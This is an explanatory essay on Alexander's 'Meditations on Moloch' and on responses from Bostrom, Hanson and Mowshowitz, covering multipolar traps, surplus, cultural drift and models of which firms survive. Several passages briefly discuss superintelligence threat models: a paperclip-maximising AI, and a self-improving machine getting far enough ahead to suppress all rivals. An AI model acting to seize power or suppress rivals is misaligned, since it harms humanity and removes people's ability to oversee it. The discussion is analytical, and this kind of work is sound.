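# Slack, surplus and coordination as temporary brakes on destructive competition

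## The 2014 argument that four brakes hold competition back

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, published the essay "Meditations on Moloch" on his blog Slate Star Codex in July 2014. It is about situations that persist even though everyone involved dislikes them, because each person has an incentive to keep them going. Alexander took the name from Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl", where Moloch, an ancient god to whom worshippers sacrificed children, stands for whatever makes civilisation so much worse than it could be. In the essay, Moloch stands for competition that rewards people for sacrificing what they care about.

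Alexander's main claim is that in the long run competition, left to itself, strips out the things people value for their own sake, such as art, kindness and leisure, unless those things help them compete. Four things currently slow this down: spare resources, physical limits, markets and elections that reward pleasing people, and coordination. He argues that technology erodes all four. If he is right, the comfortable present is temporary, and only a superintelligence (a machine far more capable than any human) that shared human values could make it last.

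### The fish farms

In a multipolar trap, each competitor gains by giving up something they all value, and all end up worse off. Alexander gives fourteen examples, from the prisoner's dilemma to arms races. The only one with full numbers is a lake of fish farms. He had already used it in a critique of libertarianism, which was later reposted as *[REPOST] The Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2017).

A thousand identical farms share the lake. In clean water each would earn $1,000 a month. Each farm's waste costs every farm on the lake, itself included, $1 a month, so when all thousand pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter stops one farm's waste and costs $300 a month to run. If *n* farms run without filters, a farm without one earns 1,000 − *n* dollars and a farm with one earns 700 − *n*.

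| Farms without a filter | Profit with a filter | Profit without a filter | Whole lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | – | $700,000 |
| 1 | $699 | $999 | $699,300 |
| 400 | $300 | $600 | $420,000 |
| 999 | −$299 | $1 | $700 |
| 1,000 | – | $0 | $0 |

A farmer who switches his filter off saves $300 a month and loses $1 to dirtier water, so he gains $299 whatever the others do, while the other 999 farms lose $1 each. In Alexander's example, a farmer called Steve switches off first and makes $999 while everyone else makes $699, and his neighbours notice and copy him. By the time 300 farms have switched off, the defectors earn no more than they did when everybody filtered. At 400, Steve earns only $600. But no farmer gains by turning his filter back on alone. Even when every farm has switched off and earns nothing, a farmer who did so would lose $299 a month.

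Steve then proposes a Filter Pact. Everyone signs except Mike, who now earns $999, and cooperation starts to unravel again. The voluntary pact fails for the same reason as the voluntary filter, since each farmer does best by staying out while the rest sign. In Alexander's version, Steve solves the problem by declaring himself King of the Lake and threatening force against anyone who doesn't filter. Dividing the lake into private plots wouldn't help, because the waste drifts across the boundaries. The trap exists whenever a filter costs more than the $1 it saves its owner and less than the $1,000 it saves all the farmers combined.

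The farmers have only one thing to give up. Alexander worries more about a race to the bottom, in which competitors in such a trap give up one value after another until no one has anything left to trade for an advantage.

### Temptation and selection

The lake is a trap for a fixed set of agents. The same thousand farmers are there throughout, they still want clean water, and most of them would welcome an enforced rule. In another of Alexander's examples, the population changes. A few rats land on an island full of food and spend their days eating and making art. They breed until there are ten thousand, the most the island can feed, and from then on some of each generation die. One sect gives up art to spend more time scrounging for food, and slightly fewer of its members die each generation. Eventually no rats make art, and any sect that tries to revive it goes extinct.

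The artists in this story leave fewer descendants than the other rats, so the population can change even if every artist stays loyal to art. This is selection, meaning change in a population because some of its members grow, survive or attract imitators more than others do.

Alexander treats temptation and selection as one process, which often does no harm. A garment maker in a cutthroat industry faces both. He can cut wages because he fears bankruptcy, or refuse and go bankrupt, and either way the industry ends up paying low wages. But temptation and selection stop operating under different conditions. Temptation can take effect within months, and a credible penalty stops it. So would a modest amount of goodwill. A farmer who counted each dollar of his neighbours' profits as worth 30 cents of his own would leave his filter on. Goodwill is a much weaker defence against selection, because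 if it puts people at a disadvantage, it is one of the traits that selection removes. Selection also requires differences that pass from parent to offspring (or from a firm to its imitators) and enough time for them to compound, while the lake example requires neither. Evidence that people cooperate in repeated dilemmas is therefore relevant to temptation but has little bearing on selection.

Alexander separately treats education, scientific publishing, corporate welfare and the US Congress as four milder cases. Competition there is too weak to push anyone down to subsistence, the income at which a population just replaces itself, but incentives still keep wasteful practices in place. A scientist who alone adopts stricter statistics gets fewer striking results, so she waits for everyone else to go first. These systems remain tolerable, and they aren't the kind of race that the long-run argument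 is about.

### The four brakes

If traps are so common, it's odd that so many people live as well as they do. Alexander attributes this to four brakes, meaning things that stop or slow a race to the bottom. He considers coordination a good reason for people living well and calls the other three bad reasons.

By "excess resources" he means surplus, the resources a society has per head beyond what bare survival needs. He compares it to a dead whale sinking to the sea floor, where food is scarce. The first animals to find it have more than they need, but then others arrive, the faster breeders multiply, and the surplus ends. He thinks people today have a similar temporary surplus, which lets them spend time on music or philosophy without losing everything to rivals who don't. Surplus differs from slack, which is the resources, time or capacity an agent or organisation has beyond what its present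 competition demands. A monastery in a poor country may therefore have far more slack than a supermarket chain in a rich one.

Physical limits are the grimmest of the four brakes. If a slave owner tries to save money by withholding food and sleep, output collapses, so competition in cruelty stops short of the worst imaginable treatment. Alexander cites the historian John Moes, who argued that ancient slave owners often paid wages and let slaves buy their freedom because supervision is expensive and whipping gets poor results from skilled workers. Pregnancy also limits a sect that wants to outnumber everyone else, since each child takes nine months to bear and then has to be raised.

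Alexander calls one brake "utility maximization", by which he means that the competition itself partly rewards giving people what they want. Firms succeed by satisfying customers and keeping workers, and politicians succeed by satisfying voters. The name is confusing because the phrase usually describes how an agent makes choices, so a reader could easily mistake the brake for a limit on how hard agents optimise. "Tie to human wants" is a better label. The brake holds even when competitors are ruthless, as long as they have to satisfy somebody to win.

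Alexander's example is a coffee plantation in Ethiopia. It can't let quality slip too far or Americans will stop buying, and it can't cut wages too far or Ethiopians will stop working there. He then gives cases in which the growers have little or no incentive to protect something people value, though they are no greedier than before. They might find a pesticide that raises yields but sickens customers who don't know about it. A baby boom might leave five applicants for every job, or someone might invent a coffee-picking robot. The plantation might also cover the habitat of a rare bird that neither customers nor workers care about. Elections have the same weakness. A politician who shortens excessive prison terms may be doing the right thing but still lose office if one released convict kills someone.

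The last brake is coordination, which means agreeing on a rule and having a way to enforce it. Governments are the obvious example, but Alexander also counts groups such as guilds, religions, friendships and students who shun cheats. He calls the opposite of a trap a garden, and the gardener is the single power that ends the competition and protects human values inside it. Ordinary institutions fall well short of that because the people who run them are themselves competing for votes, jobs and prestige. Alexander briefly considers monarchy as a way around this problem and weighs it against the danger of a ruler like Stalin.

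### Why technology is supposed to release the brakes

Alexander makes the next part of the case in a rush of images. Laid out as premises, it runs roughly like this:

1. Where competitors can trade a value for an advantage and competition is fierce enough, some will, and the rest must follow or disappear. New technology keeps creating such trades. No country could fall into a nuclear arms race before nuclear weapons existed.
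2. Physical limits give way to engineering. Meal substitutes and stimulants reduce a slave's need for food and sleep, GPS makes escape harder, and a robot needs no food or sleep at all.
3. Surplus lasts only while population grows more slowly than resources. Once minds can run on computers and copy themselves, those who copy will outnumber those who don't until everyone is at subsistence, unless everyone can agree on a ban.
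4. The tie to human wants breaks when people stop being useful. A machine that does whatever a person of IQ 80 can do, better and cheaper, ends the demand for that person's labour, and later machines do the same at 120 and at 180. People without wages aren't customers either. In politics, better propaganda lets a party win votes without serving voters.
5. Coordination works only while the coordinators command most of the available force, and while nobody has built systems that are impossible to police. A superintelligence would command most of the force by itself.
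6. A community that coordinates only within its own borders still has to compete with outsiders who have given up more.
7. So human values survive in the long run only if a single power ends competition everywhere and shares those values. That power is the gardener.

Premises 2 and 3 both depend on slow human reproduction, which is a physical limit and also much of the reason surplus exists. Anyone who doubts that minds will ever copy themselves therefore has grounds to doubt both premises. Premise 5 seems to me merely asserted in one respect, because Alexander grants that the internet helps people organise but does not weigh that help against the new obstacles. He thinks the arrival of a superintelligence settles the matter, which is a claim more about who will hold power than about competition.

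Alexander describes two bad endings. In one, taken from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, a single superintelligence pursues an arbitrary goal, such as making paper clips, and destroys everything else in the process. In the other, taken from the economist Robin Hanson, copyable emulations of human minds compete until they have edited out of themselves whatever isn't profitable. Only Hanson's ending is a race to the bottom among many competitors, since in Yudkowsky's the competition is over and human values lose anyway. Whether a power strong enough to end competition is a gardener therefore depends on its goals. Alexander supposes that machines which design better machines might improve so quickly that one gets far enough ahead to suppress all rivals. He thinks the outlook would be much worse if several reached that point together.

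### Hanson and Bostrom before the essay

Alexander takes "the dream time", his phrase for the present reprieve, from Hanson. In his 2009 post *This is the Dream Time*, Hanson predicted that distant descendants would remember this era for its "consequential delusions", by which he meant false beliefs and non-adaptive values that influence history. His later post *dreamtime drift* repeats that both distant ancestors and distant descendants live closer to subsistence and behave more adaptively than people do now. Alexander accepts most of that picture and calls the future it describes a nightmare, though he admits Hanson doesn't use that word.

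Ten years before the essay, the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out much of the same structure more carefully in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, the belief that evolution will go on producing things worth having because it has so far produced minds, language and rising prosperity. He offers two scenarios in which it doesn't. In one, people become uploads, which are human brains scanned and run as software. Uploads start to hire specialised modules for arithmetic, then language, then decisions about their own lives. Those who prefer to do their own thinking gradually lose out to more efficient rivals. The end point could be a society of enormous wealth and complexity with nobody conscious in it. In the other scenario, the workers stay conscious, but success comes to depend on non-stop drudgery, and humour, play and love disappear because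 they no longer help anyone compete.

Bostrom thinks the present is different because humans are in an evolutionary disequilibrium. Anyone who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate sperm or eggs, and hardly anyone does. Humans also reproduce slowly. A couple can have about one child a year, and each child takes about 15 years to mature. Uploads would face neither delay, and their population could double in days or less. Resources couldn't keep up, he notes, because copies multiply exponentially, while even colonising space at the speed of light would add resources only polynomially.

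Bostrom also considers the hope, which Alexander passes over, that activities such as dancing and poetry might survive because future agents still need to signal. These activities may have evolved partly as extravagant, hard-to-fake signals of health or status. Bostrom doubts that the need to signal would save much. Sexual selection drives many displays in nature, but uploads would not need sex to reproduce. An auditor who can inspect an agent directly could also verify its qualities better than a display would. And many displays have little value in themselves, such as the potlatch ceremonies at which Kwakiutl chiefs competed by destroying their own wealth.

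Bostrom's remedy is a singleton, a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent threats to its own supremacy. A local power could tax mindless efficiency and subsidise worthwhile lives, but it would fall behind neighbours that didn't, and selection would then act between powers instead of within them. A singleton would have no neighbours to fall behind. The concept is broader than Alexander's gardener, since a democratic world government could be a singleton, and so could a moral code with its own means of enforcement. A singleton also doesn't protect human values by definition, as a gardener does. Bostrom is more cautious than Alexander about whether one is needed. He claims that only a singleton could avert his bad scenarios if they are the default course, but he sees no strong reason to believe that they are or that they aren't.

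### How small a cost is enough

The case for worry doesn't actually need cannibal rats or slave drivers. A small, persistent difference in growth will do. Suppose some agents keep a value and their rivals have dropped it. The rivals grow at rate *g*, and keeping the value costs *s* of growth, so the keepers grow at *g* − *s*. If *K* is the number of keepers and *R* the number of rivals, then after *t* years

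$$\frac{K(t)}{R(t)} = \frac{K(0)}{R(0)}\,e^{-st}$$

The overall growth rate *g* cancels out, so a boom doesn't improve the keepers' relative position. Starting from an even split, the ratio falls to 1/100 when *st* = ln 100, or about 4.6. With *s* at 1% a year, that takes about 460 years. If copies double every month, their growth rate is ln 2 a month, or roughly 8.3 a year. A value that lowers that rate by 1% has an *s* of 0.083 a year, so the same decline takes about 55 years.

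Surplus doesn't prevent this decline, but it can let the keepers grow in number while their share shrinks. If the rivals grow at 2% a year and the keepers at 1%, then after 460 years there are about a hundred times as many keepers as at the start, and nobody has starved. The rivals still outnumber them about a hundred to one. Bostrom distinguishes extinction from a shrinking share, and he counts a shrinking share as a disaster too, because the rivals use up resources that could have supported better lives. Someone who cares more about art surviving than about its share of the universe could accept the arithmetic and be much less alarmed. However, Bostrom doubts that a minority with a shrinking share could keep its property indefinitely. He adds that powers which foresee their own decline may abandon their values early to avoid it.

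All this rests on four assumptions. The first is that the difference passes from one generation to the next, so that keepers have offspring who are also keepers. In Alexander's example, Quiverfull, a Christian movement that favours very large families, calculated that if it began at 2% of the population and averaged eight children a family against everyone else's two, it would be half the population within three generations. The arithmetic is right, since the movement would quadruple each generation. But the calculation came with an admission that 80% of very religious children leave the church as adults. If Quiverfull lost children at that rate, it would shrink by a fifth each generation.

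The disadvantage also has to last. The formula uses the average of *s* over the whole period, so a value that carries a 1% a year disadvantage in good times and a 1% advantage in bad times loses no ground if the two balance. The argument also stops applying to a value once its benefits offset its disadvantage, perhaps because it signals trustworthiness.

The 55-year figure also assumes free expansion, with no quota, border or owner who refuses to sell standing in the rivals' way. Even without such barriers, physical limits would stop the growth. Fifty-five years of monthly doubling comes to 660 doublings, which would multiply a population by about 10<sup>200</sup>, and the observable universe contains something like 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. The copies would run out of room within a couple of decades at most. After that, the 55-year figure holds only if new copies keep replacing old ones at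 the same monthly pace, because slower turnover means slower selection. But a full world is also harsher on the keepers, since a falling share of a fixed total means falling numbers.

The last assumption is that selection has enough time to work. A disadvantage of 1% a year has to persist for more than four centuries without a war, a reform or a new technology resetting the competition, and few features of human society have lasted that long. Copyable minds are central to both Bostrom's paper and Alexander's essay because they might let selection against a mildly disadvantageous value finish within a lifetime. Without them, the process is slow enough that many kinds of accident could interrupt it.

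## Hanson's view that surplus ends and weak selection is also a danger

Robin Hanson agrees with Alexander that surplus will end, but he has never seen that as a catastrophe. In recent years he has worried more about what happens to a culture while its surplus lasts.

### Life near subsistence

In *This is the Dream Time*, Hanson argues that income growth must eventually slow almost to nothing. Even if income only doubled every century, it would grow by a factor of about 10<sup>3000</sup> in a million years, and the galaxy has only about 10<sup>70</sup> atoms. Meanwhile, groups that want many children (he names the Hutterites and Mormons) can keep growing unless strong central controls stop them. Because this argument concerns the very long run, it is compatible with the history blog post *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), which predicts rising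 living standards unless people do something as foolish as fighting a nuclear war.

Until then, rich people can live long and happily while acting on false beliefs, because their wealth keeps most mistakes from ruining them. Hanson also has an evolutionary explanation for why they spend so much on things that bring no return. For our ancestors, few physical investments lasted from good times into bad ones, but allies and a good reputation did. So people evolved to respond to good times with more leisure, charity, morals and patriotism. By ancestral standards, the whole modern era is a very good time. If he's right, some of what Alexander wants to protect began as a way of preparing for hardship.

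Hanson says that descendants living near subsistence "will be basically happy", but gives no argument for this in that post. Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty?* (2017) reports survey evidence that people in poverty don't share the romantic view of living on very little. This evidence is a good reason to doubt that poverty doesn't affect happiness, but it doesn't show that poor lives aren't worth living, and Hanson can accept that rich lives are better.

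The harder problem for Hanson is that poor people today have human minds. Alexander and Bostrom fear that selection would remove the capacity for joy, or even consciousness, and surveys of living people cannot test that. Hanson expects our descendants to redesign their minds and become a vast range of creatures, which makes his confidence about their happiness hard to justify.

Hanson did foresee a reaction like Alexander's. He predicted that future writers would compose tragedies about people of our era who were horrified by "the coming slow stable adaptive eons" and tried and failed to prevent them.

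### His doubts about a world government

Alexander's remedy also worries Hanson. In *Beware Competent World Govt* he lists three old fears about a world government: it might rot, commit civilisational suicide or forbid the colonisation of space. Unlike a badly run country, a world government would have no rivals to outdo or replace it, so it could last even if it did harm.

Hanson used to take some comfort in the incompetence of existing governments, which he thinks couldn't manage a whole world for long. But he also invented futarchy, a system in which people choose measurable goals and betting markets estimate which policies would achieve them. Several crypto organisations and an Indian health agency are trying it, according to The Generalist's *Modern Meditations* (2025). If it works as well as he hopes, he can no longer count on governments being incompetent. He imagines a world futarchy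 whose goal is to last as long as possible while pleasing its residents. It could suppress every rival while the population shrank comfortably towards extinction, and the residents might well mistake it for Alexander's gardener.

*Dangers of Competent Governance* extends the worry to government in general. Hanson suggests that past societies competed so much partly because their governments were weak, and that this kept their cultures adaptive, meaning good at surviving and spreading. More capable governments could pursue good or bad goals more effectively, so some places would quickly improve and others would quickly decay. He expects the long-run result to be highly adaptive, after a possibly painful transition. His optimism requires several governments, since a single one would have no better-run neighbour to replace it.

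### How bad norms lost their correction

In 2024, almost fifteen years after his dream-time post, Hanson asked how he had come so close to his later view and still missed it. He had noticed that cultures had become less varied and faced less selection. But he let the subject of delusions distract him, overlooked how fast culture was changing from within, and gave little thought to how painful it might be to restore strong selection.

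Hanson makes the argument most fully in *Our Big Oops*. Humans succeed because they copy one another's behaviour reliably, and selection acts on what they copy. This works only if there are enough different cultures and selection among them is strong relative to how fast cultures and their surroundings change.

Hanson argues that these conditions held three hundred years ago. The world had hundreds of thousands of largely independent peasant cultures, all reluctant to change. The world's population doubled only about once every thousand years, so the cultures' surroundings also changed slowly. War, famine and disease struck often, and neighbours soon replaced any culture that drifted into harmful habits.

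Each part of that correction has since weakened. A few hundred national cultures absorbed the peasant ones, and then a single elite culture came to dominate the world. Cultures hardly ever die now because of peace, health and wealth. The world economy doubles in less than twenty years, and people admire activists who push for cultural change that has little to do with survival. Hanson calls the result cultural drift.

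Hanson exempts anything that people can easily vary on their own. A firm can try a new machine without asking anyone, and others will copy it if it works, so technology and business practice keep improving. But a couple can't decide by themselves what earns respect or at what age people marry. Hanson compares such shared norms to the features that define a species. His 2024 talk, as outlined in *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, starts from the premise that evolution between species matters more than evolution within them, and he thinks the same is true of cultures.

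### Low fertility as evidence

Hanson's main evidence is falling fertility. He writes in *How Weak Is Cultural Evolution?* that healthy species don't decline in times of plenty and peace, so something must have gone wrong. Old habits may no longer lead to children in new conditions. People still pursue sex and status, but contraception separates sex from children, and status now requires years of education. Pensions have also replaced children as security in old age. Selection may also have become too weak to correct such habits quickly. Both explanations could be true, but only weakened selection supports his wider claim about norms.

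Hanson asked five large language models to estimate how much slower correction has become. Their median answer was a factor of about 5.5, so a mistake that once took 50 years to correct would now take about 275. These answers are not independent evidence of the slowdown.

A simple model shows what such a slowdown would do. Let *x* be the gap between a norm and the norm that would best help its culture survive. Selection closes the gap at a rate *k*. A steady push *b* widens it, and random changes of size *σ* move it either way:

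$$dx = (b - kx)\,dt + \sigma\,dW$$

where *dW* stands for random noise. In the long run the gap averages *b*/*k*, with a random spread around that average of *σ*/√(2*k*). If *k* falls by a factor of 5.5, the average gap grows 5.5 times, while the spread grows only about 2.3 times. Weaker selection therefore magnifies a steady push more than it magnifies random wandering, which makes "drift" a slightly misleading name for the danger.

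Hanson's account also includes steady pushes on culture. He suspects that rich societies are returning to the habits of foragers, with more leisure, travel and democracy, and less work, religion and fertility. Acerbi and de Courson's *Weak content preferences stabilize culture* gives some support to this part of his account. In its models, people copy one another in ways that favour no particular content, but they also have weak, stable preferences of their own, which determine where the culture settles. This makes it less plausible that culture follows a purely random walk, but it leaves open whether the preferred norms help a culture survive.

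The memetics blog post *The infertility epidemic* (2025) proposes a different steady pressure. It blames memes, ideas that spread by copying, for diverting people from raising children to spreading ideas. The post offers no data to distinguish this from simpler explanations such as contraception. An earlier post on the same blog makes the sharper objection that if too much undirected change were the problem, science, mathematics and language should be going wrong too. Hanson can reply that one researcher can test a new method alone, but this works less well for language, which nobody can change alone and which shows no obvious decay.

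### What would happen next

Hanson projects that population and the economy will peak and decline, and that innovation will then stop. Insular religious groups such as the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews), which have been doubling every twenty years, would dominate within a few centuries. At that pace, a group of one million would reach eight billion in about 260 years if its children stayed. Hanson expects the winners to grow rich and peaceful in turn, build a new world culture and start drifting again.

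*Considerations on Cultural Drift*, a broadly sympathetic essay that followed a long interview with Hanson, considers innovation the weakest step in his argument. He relies on economic models in which fewer people produce fewer ideas. Charles Jones, the economist behind one of those models, says his results are not a forecast. The anthropologist Robert Boyd thinks scientific institutions have made progress less dependent on population size, and that a larger population brings diminishing returns anyway. Hanson replies that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics. He accepts that cheap human-level AI could keep innovation going but doubts it will arrive within the next 50 to 100 years. The essay considers this too pessimistic given recent progress.

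Even if Hanson is right about all of this, he is forecasting a long decline followed by recovery under people with different values. The essay describes an embarrassed first reaction that this didn't sound so bad, at least compared with a one-in-six chance of human extinction this century.

### Drift or moral progress

Many of the changes Hanson calls drift look like improvement to other people. The philosopher Michael Huemer points out that attitudes to slavery, torture, war and women's suffrage have moved in the same direction for centuries in nearly every society. He infers that people are slowly learning objective moral truths.

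Hanson's *Testing Moral Progress* replies that rational learning wouldn't produce a steady trend. Someone who expects to think better of democracy next year should think better of it already, so only surprises should change her opinion. This is correct for an ideal reasoner but proves little about real ones. For example, a sound scientific idea can spread steadily for decades as stubborn opponents retire.

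His evidence about wealth is stronger. National values differ along two main factors, one of which closely follows average national wealth. Countries move along it as they get richer, and an unusual jump in wealth brings an unusual jump in values. Yet within a country, the people who hold these values more strongly aren't richer on average. Hanson concludes that a society's wealth changes its values, and that this accounts for much of what Huemer wants to explain. Perhaps it does, but a belief can have a social cause and still be true. For example, people in rich countries believe in germs partly because their countries can afford laboratories. A predictable effect of wealth also counts against the idea that values change at random.

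The same moral change can be both drift and progress. In *Your conscience is not a moral oracle*, Hanson judges moral views by whether they are adaptive, and says that feelings of conscience give us no direct access to moral truth. By that standard, abolishing torture would count as decay if it made a society less likely to survive, but evidence about survival can't show whether abolition was right.

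Hanson's argument for people who reject his standard is that maladaptive lineages disappear, and descendants have to exist to achieve anything. This is a good reason to keep a culture alive, but it is a reason to make the culture as competitive as possible only if falling behind means dying out.

### Whether enough separate cultures remain

Hanson supports his claim that cultural variety has fallen with rough counts of cultures, but he doesn't measure how much their norms differ. He was less sure of the decline in an older post, *Testing Moral Progress*. Replying to Huemer's claim that moral beliefs converge, he wrote that it wasn't obvious to him that opinion varied less than it had thousands of years ago. He noted that national values still differed enough for researchers to sort them by factor. He may have changed his mind, but his later argument needs better evidence of convergence than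 he has given.

The Amish and the Haredim also show that selection hasn't stopped. One reader asked Hanson why he didn't celebrate their growth, since it is the cultural evolution he says he wants. His own account suggests that differences in fertility take centuries to have their effect, and civilisation may fall in the meantime. More such groups would help, but most small communities lose their children to the surrounding culture unless they shut it out, and few people want governments to encourage such isolation.

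### The disagreement with Alexander

Alexander and Hanson both hold that slack lets people keep values that don't help them compete. In the model above, such a value is a gap that selection hasn't closed. Alexander fears that strong selection (a large *k*) would close the gap and eliminate the value, while Hanson fears that under weak selection (a small *k*) the gap can widen until the culture fails.

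Hanson's argument also exposes a weakness in relying on slack to protect values, since weak selection lets people keep their values but also lets their grandchildren exchange them for others. Alexander would have a gardener hold values in place. Hanson would rather have market estimates of a society's future success guide its norms, and he proposes goals that a falling civilisation couldn't meet, such as a million people living in space. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* points out that people's wish to save parts of their culture from natural selection is, on Hanson's account, helping to destroy that culture.

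Which danger is more urgent depends largely on timing. If minds that can be copied arrive within decades, fierce competition could return long before low fertility has done much damage, but if they take centuries, the decline Hanson describes has time to unfold. Hanson considers the first case in *Our Big Oops*, where he observes that human-level AIs or emulated minds would naturally earn subsistence wages, but would strengthen cultural selection only if they were free to evolve their own cultures. He therefore lists the future that Alexander calls a nightmare among the things that might repair cultural evolution, alongside a return of poverty, war and disease, whose costs he calls "obviously severe".

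## The view that competition is imperfect and slack pays for itself

Alexander and Hanson disagree about whether slack is good for people, but both treat it as something that strong competition takes away. Other writers think that slack often helps those who have it win, and that competition is rarely strong enough to remove it. One of them is Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger from whom Alexander took the word "slack". His argument starts from the economic model of perfect competition.

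### What perfect competition implies

A market is perfectly competitive when it has many buyers and sellers, everyone sells the same product, firms can enter and leave freely, and everybody knows the prices. No seller can then charge more than it costs to produce one more unit, because customers would go elsewhere. New firms keep entering until economic profit falls to zero.

Economic profit is what remains after subtracting all costs, including whatever the owner could have earned elsewhere. Suppose a baker takes in $100,000 a year and spends $55,000 on flour, rent and wages. If she could earn $42,000 working for another bakery and $3,000 in interest on the money she put into her ovens, her economic profit is zero. She still takes home $45,000. Her customers also gain. Someone who would have paid $5 for a loaf but pays $3 is $2 better off.

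Competition between firms doesn't by itself push wages down to subsistence. That requires the supply of workers to grow whenever wages rise above the survival level, as it would if people had more children whenever they had money to spare. For about two centuries, though, people have mostly had fewer children as they grew richer. Minds that copy themselves would make the supply of workers grow with wages again, but that effect would come from population growth, not from competition between firms.

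### Mowshowitz's argument

In *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019), Mowshowitz goes through Alexander's fourteen examples and replies that things usually turn out better than the theory predicts. Kingdoms don't reliably expand until they break, and coffee isn't regularly poisoned. Most people in poor societies still have lives outside work, and scientists have cooperated to expose bad statistics in their own fields.

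His next post, *Perfect Competition* (2019), turns this into a short proof. Perfect competition would destroy everything people value except the thing they compete over. People still have much that they value, so competition is imperfect.

Readers who knew some economics objected to the first premise, for the reasons the baker illustrates. Customers and workers benefit from perfectly competitive markets, and they can spend what they gain on art or leisure. Capital also earns a return as long as it is scarce. Mowshowitz replied that he meant a world in which everyone competes perfectly at everything, including for work, and in which production can expand so easily that labour is never scarce. In that world, anyone who spent an hour or a dollar on anything but competing would lose their job to a rival who didn't. He calls this an "incredibly strong and alien assumption". The premise is plausible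 under that assumption, on which it depends almost entirely, but it is false for the textbook market.

The conclusion also contradicts less of Alexander's case than the title *Moloch Hasn't Won* suggests. Alexander never claimed that competition is perfect now, and his four brakes are reasons why it isn't. Mowshowitz accepts that "not today" is no answer to a superintelligence, and that he doesn't know what happens in the very long run. He disagrees mainly with people who despair about the present.

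He thinks such despair does harm. People who expect their rivals to give up everything may do so first, much as players who know when a repeated prisoner's dilemma will end can reason backwards from betrayal in the last round to betrayal in the first. This temptation depends on what people believe about their rivals, so those who learn that their rivals are less ruthless than they feared have less reason to give in.

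Mowshowitz also describes markets where firms do worse than under perfect competition because they can't easily leave. His examples are ride-hailing and, at times, airlines. Companies pay heavily to enter, each hoping to dominate later, and when too many make the same bet they all lose money.

He argues that things don't get even worse because stripped-down systems are fragile. When nobody has the slack to look beyond the short term, people neglect children, maintenance and shared norms, and eventually some new threat brings down the whole order. Societies and firms with reserves survive such shocks more often. But he concedes that shocks might stop in a static, technologically advanced future, and then fragility would no longer keep things from getting worse.

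### When people know one another

Alexander's traps also seem easier to escape when the people in them have families and friends. In one of his examples, everyone must spend eight hours a day giving themselves electric shocks, and must kill anyone who refuses, objects or fails to enforce the rule. Everybody hates the rule, but it persists because each person expects the others to enforce it. One critic replied that a dissenter could start by talking to family over dinner. Relatives are unlikely to kill one another over a rule they all hate, and once they have admitted to each other that they hate it, they can sound out their friends.

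The same critic argued that most real dilemmas are repeated, which lets people punish cheats, and that Alexander's pessimism would largely disappear if he assumed people were 95% selfish instead of 100%. In the fish-farm example, however, a farmer who was 95% selfish would still turn his filter off, because he would value a neighbour's dollar at 5 cents and would have to value it at about 30 cents to leave the filter on.

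Norms and repeated dealings can do much more than this, because they change what a cheat can expect from his neighbours. Like goodwill, though, they mainly curb the temptation to cheat and do much less to counter selection.

### Which firms survive

Economists have long argued about whether markets eliminate firms that pursue anything besides profit. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, pointed out that when results are uncertain, nobody can choose the action that will earn the most. A firm survives if it makes some profit, however it does so, and for that it needs to be better than its actual competitors, who may be mediocre.

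Alchian imagines thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, though none of them planned it. He also borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair plays until the winner of the first toss loses his lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, so a firm's long survival is weak evidence of its owners' skill.

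If survival depends on being better than actual rivals, firms can keep expensive values as long as their rivals compete no harder than they do. But if one firm gives up more of its values, it raises the standard for all the others, as happened with Alexander's rats.

In 1953, Milton Friedman drew a stronger conclusion than Alchian had. He argued that firms that act like profit-maximisers, whether or not they intend to, will prosper and expand, while other firms lose resources unless outsiders prop them up. Economists can therefore treat firms as if they maximised profit. Sidney Winter, later writing with Richard Nelson, doubted that selection was so dependable. Firms follow routines because the most profitable course is hard to work out, and a routine that earns the most in one market may not do so after conditions change. Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*,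 discuss this doubt but find that maximisers win under reasonable conditions if firms can grow only by reinvesting their earnings.

Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, reached a stranger result. In the simplest version of their model, a firm's yearly earnings vary randomly, with mean *m* and variance *σ*². Earnings go into a reserve *y*, the owner draws payouts from it, and the firm fails when the reserve reaches zero. Maximising profit means maximising the expected value of all future payouts, with later ones discounted.

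The best way to do this is to pay out nothing until the reserve reaches a certain level, then pay out everything above it. Beyond that level, another dollar in the reserve is worth less to the owner than a dollar in hand. But a reserve that never grows past a fixed level will eventually meet a run of losses long enough to empty it. The profit-maximising firm therefore fails with probability 1. An owner who instead draws a steady amount *w*, less than *m*, lets the reserve grow, and the firm has a chance of lasting forever:

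$$P(\text{survival}) = 1 - e^{-2(m-w)y/\sigma^2}$$

If a firm earns $1 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of $2 million, and the interest rate is 5%, the profit-maximising owner caps the reserve at about $8.4 million. A firm that starts with that reserve lasts about 120 years on average. At an interest rate of 10%, the cap is $5.7 million and the average life is about 28 years. If a cautious owner starts with the same $8.4 million and draws $500,000 a year, the firm has an 88% chance of never failing, but the expected payouts are worth about $9.4 million today, against $20 million under the profit-maximising policy.

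Some firms are productive enough to pay investors the going rate and still have money to spare, so they can attract finance even with a cautious owner. If every firm had the same opportunities, investors would refuse to finance such an owner. Dutta and Radner show that if firms this productive keep entering the market and some of their owners put survival first, profit-maximisers eventually make up a negligible fraction of existing firms.

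The result does not hold if anyone can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit, because investors then have no reason to fund an owner who does anything but maximise profit. Ordinary firms cannot be copied this way, but minds that run as software might come close, so the model is less reassuring about the future that worries Alexander than about the present.

Counting firms can also mislead. Dutta and Radner mention an earlier model, by Dutta and Rangarajan Sundaram, in which firms that put survival first come to dominate the population, but the few remaining profit-maximisers hold most of the wealth. Anyone who cares, as Bostrom does, about what happens to most of the world's resources would see that as a defeat.

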